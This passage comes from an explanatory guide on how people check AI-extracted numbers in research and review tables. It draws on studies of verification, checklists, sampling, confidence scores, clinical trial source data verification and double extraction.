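| General information | 76.1 | 80.1 | 74.2 |
| Who may take part in the trial | 77.6 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Treatments | 68.6 | 67.3 | 55.5 |
| Requirements for trial sites | 46.2 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Schedule of visits | 71.3 | 68.6 | 66.0 |

The unchecked system scored about 70 and the corrected sheets about 73, averaged over the mix of categories in the pre-filled sheets. The coordinators greatly improved only one category, the rules on who may take part, where they also did very well alone. In the other categories, the corrected sheets scored much the same as the unchecked output. This suggests that most of the advantage over the empty sheets came from the AI system rather than the correction.

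That reading needs caution because the unchecked scores come from a different set of items, and each category has only 7 to 11 corrected sheets. GPT-4o scored the sheets against a reference standard that two AI models had helped write and a third had adjudicated. The reference was more detailed than what people usually write, which would have lowered the scores of the empty sheets. The researchers also work for Banting Health AI, the company behind the system.

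When coordinators started with empty sheets, they left difficult fields blank, wrote a drug's name as "TPI 28" instead of "TPI 287", and dropped a digit from a trial's registration number. Errors like these show why people like having AI help. Of the 12 coordinators who answered a survey afterwards, 11 said that the AI had reduced their thinking or decision-making. They meant this as praise, but thinking less can also lead people to miss a wrong value.

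Verifiers change a good deal in day-to-day work. In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions* (Nielsen, Bricca and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-5, extracted data from 76 publications, and two people verified the output one after the other. They made minor changes for 43 publications (57%), mainly to make descriptions consistent and to calculate figures that the publications did not state. Nobody counted the errors that both verifiers missed, so the 57% doesn't measure the share of errors they found.

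Two newer projects could give clearer answers. One is a randomised trial described in *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Some participants have an AI extract numbers and then check them, while the others use double extraction, in which two people extract the same data. Both groups work on the same ten medical trials and extract only group sizes and the number of patients who had a given outcome, so the result will apply directly to numerical tables. The team planned to publish in 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

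The other project, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, uses a current model family and a larger sample. According to its protocol (2026), one team checks the data that Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts from 100 child health trials, while a second team extracts data without AI. The researchers keep Claude's unchecked answers, so they could work out how many errors the verifier removed. But an adjudicator will examine only the answers where the two teams differ, so any error that both teams make will go unnoticed.

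### Showing the source beside each value

Verifiers spend much of their time finding the right passage, and several tools now do this automatically. EviStreams, built for systematic reviews in medicine, stores a word-for-word quotation and a page number with every value (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026, *EVISTREAMS*). Reviewers can open the quotation in the original PDF. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes TrialMind, a similar system that lets users click on a value to see the text it came from. Elicit, which sells AI tools for literature reviews, advertises that each value is one click from its source, so that verification doesn't use up the time that AI has saved.

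Showing reviewers the source of each answer could plausibly save time, but there is very little evidence that it helps them catch more errors. Wang and colleagues had two participants extract data from ten studies each, five by hand and five by correcting TrialMind's output. Compared with extraction by hand, correcting the output raised accuracy by 23.5% and cut the time by 63.4%. An experiment this small is only a pilot. The participants had source links whenever they had the AI's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the links from that of the answers. Kosuri and colleagues measured how accurately models extract data through EviStreams, but did not test whether its quotations help reviewers find more errors.

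A quotation must help more with some types of error than with others. It should make invented values easy to spot. When Wang and colleagues analysed 76 failed extractions of trial results, only 3 contained invented data, and these were easy to identify because they came without a reference. Inaccurate values were far more common, with 36 cases. Often the paper reported the same quantity in several places, for instance once for all patients and once for those with a particular cancer. A quotation from the wrong place is still genuine and contains the number in the cell, so a reviewer who only checks that the two match will accept the wrong value.

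Kosuri and colleagues classified about 300 genuine model errors in a sample chosen to contain many. In 160 of them, the model had confused details such as treatment groups, time points or patient populations. A short quotation may not reveal this kind of error unless it includes the table's headings. Another 138 were missing rows or values that the model wrongly described as not reported. For these, there may be no quotation to check, so the reviewer has to search the paper.

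EviStreams also has two reviewers check each paper without seeing each other's entries, and a third person resolves their disagreements. But both reviewers see the AI's value. If both accept the same wrong number, the software marks the cell "Agreed" and the third person has no disagreement to resolve.

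## Does a checklist help the person who checks?

A checklist can help, but most of the experiments found little or no benefit from simply giving people a list. None seems to have tested a checklist on people who compare AI-extracted numbers with their sources.

Someone who is only asked whether a table looks right must decide what to check, and can answer without opening the source. A checklist replaces that judgement with separate questions whose answers the checker can point to. "Is this accuracy correct?" is a poor item because it restates the whole task. "What heading stands above this number in the log?" is better because the answer is a few words that the checker can copy and a colleague can confirm.

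### A checklist for a results table

This list covers the errors in the earlier example of the two image filters, plus some that are common in tables taken from papers.

| Item | Question | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Source location | Which page and table, or which file and line, contains the number? | Invented value |
| Group | Which group or run does it belong to in the source? | Misattributed number |
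| Measure | What is it called in the source? | Misattributed number |
| Time point | At which date, visit or training step did someone measure it? | Misattributed number |
| Unit | What is the unit in the source, and in the column heading? | Wrong unit |
| Sign | Which of the two compared values is larger? | Wrong sign |
| Denominator | What is the percentage a share of, and does the division give that percentage? | Wrong arithmetic, misattributed number |
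| Type of spread | What does the source call the number after "±"? | Misattributed number |
| Rounding | What is the full value in the source, and does it round to the one in the cell? | Wrong digit |
| Totals | What do the sums and differences come to when redone? | Wrong arithmetic |
| Missing rows | How many groups or runs are in the source, and how many in the table? | Omission |
| Agreement with the text | Which cells support each claim in the summary? | Claim that goes beyond the results |

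The checklist item on measure would expose the misattributed 86.2 in that example. The checker would have to write down the number's label from the log, "validation accuracy", which doesn't match the column heading.

The checklist includes an item on spread because papers use "±" for different things. A standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, while a standard error describes how uncertain their average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so with 25 results, confusing the two puts the spread off by a factor of five.

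Applying the denominator item would have caught an error in a paper about checklists. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28 of 41 people in one group found a certain software flaw, but gives this as 61% instead of 68%. The 61% matches another group, in which 25 of 41 people found the flaw. Adding up the groups shows that the count of 28 is right, so the error is in the percentage.

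Nine of the twelve items apply to single cells, so a table of 200 cells requires 1,800 answers, or five hours of work at ten seconds each. When a column comes from one table in one source, the checker can answer the questions about measure, unit and spread once for the column. In a review with a different paper in every row, she has to answer them for each paper.

### Published checklists for AI output

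Published checklists differ in how many of their items a person can check against a source. *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, has thirteen items for spreadsheets that forecast a company's finances. The accountant can check most of them by looking in the file for hidden rows, links to other files, formulas that change from one month to the next, and numbers typed in where a formula should be. A few, such as whether depreciation is "reasonable", require judgement.

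None of the thirteen items requires the accountant to compare a number with its source document. If the AI took last year's revenue from the wrong column of the accounts, the spreadsheet could still pass every item. The list does include a warning against letting the AI answer the questions. Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute describes asking an AI about links to other files and getting a wrong answer, which the AI retracted when he objected.

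The first step in MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter in a guide for researchers, is to find the original source for every factual claim and confirm that it supports what the AI wrote. This would expose an invented reference, but it is a single broad instruction, and someone who finds 86.2 in the log may think she has followed it.

MIDAS also recommends a "voice and judgment review", in which researchers ask whether an argument is still their own. They have no outside source to check this against, but MIDAS suggests writing down their position before using the AI, which at least gives them an earlier text for comparison. For a table of numbers, ICAEW's list is useful for checking formulas and structure, and MIDAS's for checking references. Neither has separate questions about whether a number is matched to the right group, measure and time point, which is where misattributions arise.

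### Experiments with software reviewers

The best-known experiments come from software engineering, where reviewers look for faults in documents or code. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students inspect descriptions of what a program should do. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and published it under the same title. Participants worked in teams of three and had two hours to read each document alone before meeting to combine their findings. The two documents contained 42 and 26 known faults, none of them planted.

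The researchers compared three ways of reading. Unguided reviewers received only a list of fault categories. Checklist reviewers also received detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the scenario teams, each member followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, for example missing functions or inconsistent data types. Averaging the results for individual teams gives these detection rates:

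| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

The checklist did not help either population, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it. Scenarios worked best, even though Porter and Votta estimated that they covered only about half the faults the checklist did.

These results are stronger evidence against broad checklist questions than against checklists in general. With a question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", the reviewer still has to work out how to find the answer. The reviewers without a checklist also had some guidance, since they knew the fault categories. The figures for professionals come from only four inspections per method.

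Later studies disagree about scenarios. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original team's materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined experiments on a related method, in which each reviewer reads as a different user of the document, such as a tester. Teams using this method were more effective than unguided teams but less effective than teams with checklists. The paper also found strong signs of researcher bias, so favourable results for any of these methods deserve some suspicion.

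Braz and colleagues separated the effect of a checklist from that of knowing what to look for. They randomly assigned 150 participants, mostly professional developers, to four groups and asked them to review code with two planted security flaws. One flaw revealed sensitive information in an error message, and the other was an outdated method of protecting passwords.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the revealing message | Found the outdated method |
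|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a short checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Telling people to look for security problems raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%, while adding a checklist made almost no further difference. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points from the checklist. The instruction made detection about four and a half times as likely. Braz and colleagues write that it made detection eight times more probable, but their figure refers to the odds, which are the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it.

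This suggests that a team should at least tell the person checking a table of results which errors to expect. An instruction such as "Look for numbers from the wrong group or the wrong date" takes almost no time to give and may provide much of the benefit of a checklist.

Two other experiments found small differences that could be due to chance. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested about 70 developers, most of whom rarely reviewed code. The developers found 7.0% of the defects without guidance, 9.7% with a checklist and 7.3% with software that led them through the list step by step. The guided version took half an hour longer. With detection rates this low, the experiment had little chance of revealing a benefit.

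The survey *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simple ones. The results of Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues only partly fit this conclusion, because the checklist group did better than the unguided group on the easiest task as well as the hardest.

In *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (2026), Strickroth had students in Munich judge whether their classmates' programs were correct. Students with a checklist recognised 45% of the wrong programs, compared with 33% for students with no support. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups reviewed different mixes of tasks. Both groups were very confident in their judgements, although they accepted more than half of the wrong programs.

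### Evidence from outside software

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest to testing a checklist on AI-extracted numbers. Participants missed most of the values that broke the rules shown on their screens. But they didn't have to answer a question about each rule, so the experiment shows only that displaying rules is not enough.

Medical journals have long used reporting guidelines, which list what a paper about a certain type of study must contain. Feedback suggested that the checklist format of most guidelines didn't encourage people to use them while writing. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, therefore ran a randomised trial of templates that built these items into the writing process. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made articles more complete.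 This evidence is about omissions, so it bears mainly on the item about missing rows.

### Why checklists fail, and what might help

The simplest way to defeat a checklist is to tick the boxes without looking. The software used by Braz and colleagues warned participants about unanswered items, but it accepted "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" without any evidence. Ticking without looking is harder when the checker has to record evidence, for example by writing "source: hours; table: minutes" instead of ticking "unit correct". She could still invent an answer, but a colleague could discover that by opening the source.

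In Strickroth's study, reviewers who downloaded the program files, and could then run the code, recognised 71% of the wrong programs, compared with 32% for the other reviewers. Only 35 reviews involved a download, and the students who downloaded the files may already have been more capable or more careful. Still, it makes sense to design checklist items that people can't answer without opening the source.

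The evidence should come from the source itself, not from a model's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares aids for people who check AI-generated answers against a PDF. Passages retrieved from the document and explanations written by a model both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. For complex checks, people may be more accurate with the full document than with either aid.

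Some people look in the right place and still miss the error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it. In the study by Braz and colleagues, six participants who had been given a checklist said they missed the outdated password method for this reason. Similarly, the checklist item "type of spread" is of little use to a checker who doesn't know what a standard error is. The team needs to add a short explanation to the item or give it to someone else.

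Adding explanations and items has a drawback, because it makes the list longer. Strickroth cites a study in which longer descriptions in a marking guide made students' grading less accurate. Braz and colleagues cite the view that people are less likely to read through a long list, although their own short list did not do significantly better than the long one. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* also reports that reviewers comment more on files that appear earlier. A checker may similarly pay more attention to the first items and the first rows, so it makes sense to leave the totals to code, put the most damaging errors at the top, and have a second checker start from the bottom.

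Dividing the items between people also shortens each list. One person could follow groups, measures and time points through the whole table, while another starts from the sources and looks for missing rows. The scenario experiments give some support for this, though the failed replication makes it uncertain. The drawback is that only one person looks for each type of error. The team should combine their written findings without a meeting, because meetings added nothing overall in Porter and Votta's experiment. The professionals found another 5.0% of the faults in their meetings but failed to record 6.7% that someone had already found alone.

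Even a well-designed list leaves out some errors. The twelve items above would not catch a study that appears twice under different names, or an agent that ran every experiment on an outdated version of the dataset. Asking at the end whether anything else looks wrong gives the checker a reason to report such problems, but it has the same weakness as asking whether the table looks right.

A team can test its checklist by planting errors in a copy of a table and having some people check it with the list and others without. Some of the errors should be ones that no item covers, in case the list draws attention away from them. Reliably telling a 60% detection rate from an 80% one takes about 80 planted errors in each condition, which is too many for most projects. A smaller test can still expose a bad item. If four checkers use the list and all miss the same wrong time point, the team should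 rewrite the item meant to catch it.

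## Which numbers should be checked when there is no time to check them all?

At the pace of the emissions experiment, checking a 200-cell table takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, and working through a full checklist can take five hours. A team with less time can check the cells that affect its conclusion, a random sample, or the cells that look doubtful. It can also decide in advance to have people, not the AI, fill in certain fields. Or it can check only the cells where two extractions differ, but then it has to do the extraction twice.

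### Cells that affect the conclusion

In the image-filter example, the claim that Filter A raises accuracy by 2.5 points depends on five cells: the test accuracies of the baseline and Filter A, the number of repeats for each, and the difference between the accuracies. An error in the training time would not affect the claim.

The team can use the time it saves to check the important cells more than once. Suppose 40 of 200 cells affect the conclusion and each is 98% likely to be right. If errors are independent and checkers never make a correct cell wrong, the chances are as follows:

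| Check of the 40 cells | Chance that all 40 are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One person who finds 60% of errors | 73% |
| Three people who together find 83% | 87% |

Three people checking 40 cells make 120 comparisons, which is still fewer than the 200 that one person needs for the whole table.

The other 160 cells stay unchecked, and about three of them contain errors. Readers need to know this because someone may reuse one of those numbers for another purpose. One AI research agent's headline numbers passed a check, although most of its other numbers could not be traced.

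It is safer to choose the important cells based on the research question, before looking at the results, because an error can hide an effect as well as create one. If Filter B's true accuracy were 87.0% but the agent entered 80.7%, Filter B would look like a failure, and a checker who verified only the numbers behind the successful filter would never open Filter B's log.

### A random sample

If a share *e* of the cells is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cells contains no errors is about (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Finding no errors in 59 randomly sampled cells therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Confirming a lower error rate requires a much larger sample.

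| Error rate to rule out | Clean cells needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the table is much larger than the sample. In a 200-cell table, 51 clean cells are enough to rule out ten or more errors, but ruling out two or more takes 155. Sampling is better suited to large datasets. In a dataset of 117,889 values, like the one in Kasireddy and colleagues' study of cancer articles, 299 clean cells would be enough to show an error rate below 1%.

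A sample is also a poor way to find a few errors in a small table. If 4 of 200 cells are wrong, the chance that a sample of 30 misses all of them is (170/200) × (169/199) × (168/198) × (167/197), or 52%. A 95% chance of catching at least one would require a sample of 105 cells, more than half the table.

Checking a sample helps estimate the error rate, but it only removes the errors in that sample. On average, a sample of 30 contains 0.6 of the four errors, so even a perfect checker leaves 3.4 behind. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* cites an audit that estimated 428 errors per 10,000 fields in a database. Such an estimate helps a team decide whether the data are good enough, but it doesn't correct the errors outside the audited sample. The team should decide beforehand how many errors in the sample will trigger a full check. Otherwise it may be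 tempted to fix the few it finds and call the table checked.

*Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a team that checked key data, such as deaths and serious adverse events, for every patient and found errors in 0.47% of 7,686 values. The team checked the supporting data for only 25 of 486 patients and found 109 errors in 59,261 values (0.18%). If those 25 patients were typical, the supporting data of the other 461 contained about 2,000 more errors.

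The sampling formulas also assume that the checker notices every error in the sample. If she notices only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 59 cells puts the error rate below about 8% instead of 5%, and she would need a sample of 99 with none found to bring that limit back to 5%. Her chance of finding at least one of the four errors with a sample of 30 falls from 48% to 32%.

When errors cluster in a few papers, as they often do, a random sample of cells from the whole table is more likely to catch one than a sample of whole papers, though the checker has to open more documents. Suppose the 200 cells come from 20 papers with ten cells each, and all four errors are in one paper. A sample of 30 cells has a 48% chance of including at least one error, compared with 15% for three randomly chosen papers. When the checker finds an error, she should look at the other cells from the same paper.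 Missing rows still need a separate check that starts from the sources.

### Cells that look doubtful

Checking would be much more efficient if the checker knew which cells were most likely to be wrong. Possible signals include the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the words and digits it wrote, and how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system that extracts each number several times and sends those with middling agreement to a person, while values with high agreement can often go into the dataset unchecked.

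This saves work only if answers that stay the same across repeated runs are usually right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on difficult four-option science questions. Participants in a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that Ding treats as a frontier model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

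GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when it was steady, so steadiness barely helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who rechecked only the less steady answers would have missed about 70% of the wrong ones. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, and 36% of its steady answers were wrong. In a smaller test with Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 gave steady answers to 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those steady answers were wrong.

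These error rates don't carry over to extraction, because copying a number from a paper is far easier than answering a graduate-level science question. Some of the models' consistency also came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the models still tended to avoid the letter D, whichever answer it marked. But a model can make the same error every time on easier material too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 97.4% of 77 questions from the American law school admission test correctly at the first attempt. Taking the majority of five answers corrected none of its errors. Models have also missed the same value in all five runs when extracting data from scientific papers.

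Research on extraction itself is more encouraging, though it mostly concerns business documents. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) used GPT-4o to extract fields from invoices and compared several signals by how often each ranked a correct value above a wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | Correct value ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 69.2% |
| Probability of the text the model wrote | 70.5% |
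| Agreement among five answers | 74.4% |
| Combined score | 92.8% |

The combined score includes the model's internal probabilities, the sharpness of the image, and how well software could recognise the printed text. It also compares two readings of the document. In one, the model has to fill in each field, which makes it more likely to invent a value when the field is missing. In the other, it lists the values it finds on the page. In the group with the highest combined scores, 99.1% of values were correct, compared with 73.4% overall. But the test covered only 267 fields, and Kumar needed another 1,072 with known answers to train the score.

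Such scores can become much less reliable with a new type of document. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, trained one to judge the output of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. It ranked the correct value higher 94% of the time on familiar types of document, but only 61% and 78% of the time on two unfamiliar types of form. They also trained a score for whether the system had located the right place on the page. Labelling about 120 fields by hand improved that score's performance from 64% to over 90% on one new type of form and from 68% to 83% on the other. That is little work for a company with a million invoices, but in a 200-cell table it means checking more than half the cells before the score is useful.

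With enough labelled examples, a team can use confidence scores to decide which values people should check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system for financial documents in which the operator chooses an acceptable error rate. The system uses labelled documents to find a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted values below that limit, and people review every value below the threshold. The guarantee applies to the accepted values as a group and depends on new documents being similar to the labelled ones.

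Whichever signal a team uses, the errors left unchecked are in the cells it rates as reliable. The simplest protection is to check the doubtful cells first and then a random sample of the others. If the sample contains errors, the team shouldn't rely on the signal to rule out errors in the remaining cells.

### What clinical trials learned from checking less

Staff in clinical trials copy information from patients' medical records into a trial database. Traditionally, monitors then visited the hospitals and compared the database with the records, often value by value. This process, called source data verification, can take up a quarter of a trial's budget, according to *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023). For about the past 15 years, regulators have encouraged trial teams to concentrate on the data that matter most. One recent protocol, *The effect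 of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, calls for a full check of consent, eligibility, adverse events and the main outcomes, and a 20% check of everything else.

Two studies rechecked databases after the trials to measure how many errors remained under each approach. *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) rechecked over 3 million values from three trials that had combined full and partial checking. The 2023 study rechecked about 2 million values from four trials and compared traditional with targeted checking.

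| Values | Errors left by full or traditional checking | Errors left by partial or targeted checking |
|---|---|---|
| All values (2015 study) | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| All values (2023 study) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| Main data on whether the treatment worked (2023 study) | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Main safety data (2023 study) | 0.67% | 0.49% |

In the 2023 study, targeted checking left slightly more errors overall but only about half as many in the main data on whether the treatment worked. The difference for safety data could be due to chance. Both studies looked back at finished trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results.

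A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 trials to extensive or reduced checking. At the extensive sites, monitors checked all data for all patients. At most of the reduced-checking sites, they checked every consent form, key data for 20% to 50% of patients, and the complete data of one patient to reveal systematic errors. Independent auditors who didn't know which method a site had used found at least one major problem in 996 of 1,618 patients. The two methods performed almost identically, although extensive checking took 2.7 times as long on site. But the auditors were looking for problems such as missing consent or ineligible patients, so the result shows little about how well either method catches wrong digits.

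Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, concludes with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive monitoring at preventing serious problems. It also reports a study of source checking itself, in which targeted and full checking differed by 1.47 percentage points in remaining errors. This is over five times the difference that Andersen and colleagues found, so the accuracy lost by checking less evidently varies between trials.

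Full checking may not change a trial's conclusions. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared results before and after monitors checked all important data for 533 patients. The main result, the relative death rate in the two treatment groups, was the same to two decimal places. However, the odds ratio for tumour shrinkage, a secondary outcome, fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two datasets included different scans. The full check also missed four ineligible patients whom the original team had already identified.

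Researchers have also tried using warning signs to choose which trial sites to check. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, by Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), monitors visited 42 sites with warning signs, such as late forms or many queries, and 42 similar sites with few or none. They found new serious problems at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others. When the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, the gap widened to 86% against 60%, but a team that visited only flagged sites would still have missed serious problems at more than half of the others.

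Drug companies have used evidence like this to argue for less source checking. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 trials and found that source checking had corrected a median of 1.1% of the data. They concluded that general source checking has limited value. Most of the team worked for companies in a consortium that had developed a risk-based alternative. A low correction rate could also mean that checkers miss errors. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found no study that had measured the accuracy of source checking in absolute terms, and they warned against cutting it without knowing how many critical errors it misses.

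There are two reasons not to apply the trial results directly to AI-generated tables. First, trial databases contain fewer errors, so checking them finds less. Andersen and colleagues calculated that full checking required verifying about 370 values to avoid one error. If 2% of a table's cells are wrong, a person who finds 60% of the errors removes one for every 83 cells she checks. Second, a value in a trial database usually describes one patient out of hundreds, and random errors tend to average out. A cell in a results table may itself be the average for a whole experiment, so a single error there can reverse the conclusion.

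### Limits in advance, and current guidance

A team can prevent some errors by deciding beforehand what the model may fill in. It could let the model enter the country and study design but leave event counts to people, or allow only numbers that a paper states outright. In the bladder cancer study, a strict prompt of this kind almost always worked. Every field still needs checking, whether a model or a person fills it in.

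*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) gives 51 preliminary recommendations for literature reviews in software engineering. It limits the use of AI according to the type of task rather than how much a particular number matters. For complex extraction, it recommends that researchers define which sub-tasks the AI performs, what input each one needs and how they will compare the output with human work. When reviewers combine qualitative findings or judge the quality of studies, it restricts AI to checking what people have done.

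Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose *ARISMA*, a standard for AI-assisted reviews that ties the amount of checking directly to the consequences of an error. They refined it in consultation with 21 researchers and information specialists.

| Type of field | Examples | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Country, study design | A random sample or all values, depending on importance |
| Interpretive | Themes, barriers to a treatment | People do the coding and reconcile it with the AI's suggestions |
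| Critical numbers | Sample sizes, event counts, confidence intervals | A person checks every value against the source |

The rule for critical numbers requires checking every one, not just a sample or those with low confidence scores. Moghaddam and Alipour support it partly with a study in which some models got only 24% to 56% of means and standard deviations right. Current models do much better, but the rule is still justified because even at 98% accuracy per cell, 40 unchecked numbers are more likely than not to include an error. ARISMA also requires teams to repeat their tests of the AI when the model or the prompt changes, because an earlier sample is weak evidence about a different system's output.

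In 2025, Cochrane and three partner organisations adopted a joint position supporting the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations. The position holds reviewers responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. They must be able to show that AI doesn't compromise the rigour of a review, and they must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The position doesn't prescribe what share of the values to check, so reviewers have to justify their own choice.

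ARISMA's rule saves more time in some reviews than in others. In a survey of which methods a field uses, most cells are descriptive, so checking a sample of them may be enough. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Most of its numbers feed into that estimate, so a person has to check nearly all of them.

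## Is it better to extract the numbers again than to check them?

Re-extraction catches far more careless slips than verification does. Its advantage is much smaller when the source is confusing, because the second extractor is likely to misread it in the same way. In experiments with systematic reviewers, re-extraction left only slightly fewer errors than verification and took nearly an hour longer per paper. AI models can now do the second extraction for less than a dollar per paper, but two models often fail on the same cells.

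### How re-extraction works

The second extractor, a person or a model, receives only the sources, an empty table and the column definitions. Code or another person then compares the two versions cell by cell, and an adjudicator settles the differences, sometimes finding that both values are wrong.

A second extractor who can't see the first value can't be anchored by it or simply search the source for it. In the image-filter example, she has to look up Filter A's accuracy on the test set, and if she writes 83.9, comparing the two entries exposes the misattributed 86.2. Re-extraction should also catch more omissions. If the first table leaves Filter B's repeats blank, a second extractor who starts from the log will probably enter "2 of 5".

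Two extractions can give the same answer in different words, which makes them hard to compare. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, had four models extract details of brain stimulation from the registry entries of 67 trials in Parkinson's disease. When they counted only identical wording as agreement, pairs of models agreed on the targeted brain area in 48.6% of cases. When they treated terms such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex" as equal, agreement rose to 93.9%. An adjudicator using the first method would have spent most of her time on differences in wording. With numbers, code should convert units and round consistently before comparing values, so that 2.1 hours matches 126 minutes.

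### When both extractors are wrong

Two extractors can agree on a wrong value. Both may mistake validation accuracy for test accuracy or misread a vague column heading in the same way. The comparison then shows no difference, so nobody opens the source again.

The share of cells with such an undetected error is

*p* × *c* × *s*,

where *p* is the first extractor's error rate, *c* is the chance that the second extractor is wrong when the first is, and *s* is the chance that both then give the same wrong value.

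Suppose each extractor gets 5% of cells wrong and *s* is 0.6. If their errors are independent, the second extractor also has a 5% chance of failing on a cell that the first got wrong, so *c* is 0.05. The undetected error rate is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.15%. If both extractors find the same cells difficult, *c* might be 0.5, which makes the rate ten times as high. For a table of 200 cells, these rates give the following results.

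| Check | Undetected error rate | Errors left in 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10 |
| Verification by a person who finds 60% of errors | 2% | 4 |
| Re-extraction, correlated errors (*c* = 0.5) | 1.5% | 3 |
| Re-extraction, independent errors (*c* = 0.05) | 0.15% | 0.3 |

These figures assume that the adjudicator always finds the right value and that the verifier never introduces an error into a correct cell. Under the same assumptions, re-extraction catches 1 − *c* × *s* of the errors, so it catches more than a verifier who finds 60% of them only if *c* × *s* is below 0.4.

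A small number of disagreements does not reliably mean that the table is good. In this example, the two versions would differ in about 19 of the 200 cells if their errors were independent, but in only 12 if the errors were correlated. The team might take the lower number as good news, although the table would contain ten times as many undetected errors.

### Experiments with people

The most impressive results for doing the work twice come from typing. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets into a computer by one of three methods. One group typed the data once, another checked its entries by eye, and the third used double entry, in which people type the data a second time and the computer alerts them to differences (*Check it*, 2011). The group that checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry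 group, and did not do significantly better than the group that typed the data once.

The difference was smaller in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), but checking by eye still left 14 times as many errors as the other methods. Reading the data aloud, which is also a way of checking existing entries, worked significantly better than checking by eye.

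Double entry suits typing because typing errors are close to random. Someone who mistypes a number once will usually get it right the second time, and if she doesn't, she will probably hit a different wrong key. So both *c* and *s* are small. Extracting results from a paper also requires understanding it, and misunderstandings are much less random.

*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data on side effects from ten trials of drugs and ten of other treatments. They needed only four numbers from each trial: how many patients were in each group and how many in each had the side effect. Working alone, the students made at least one error in 64.65% of the drug trials and 59.90% of the others. The researchers then paired them at random, and each pair compared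 answers and discussed differences until they agreed. This reduced the share of trials with errors to 44.88% for drugs and 39.54% for other treatments.

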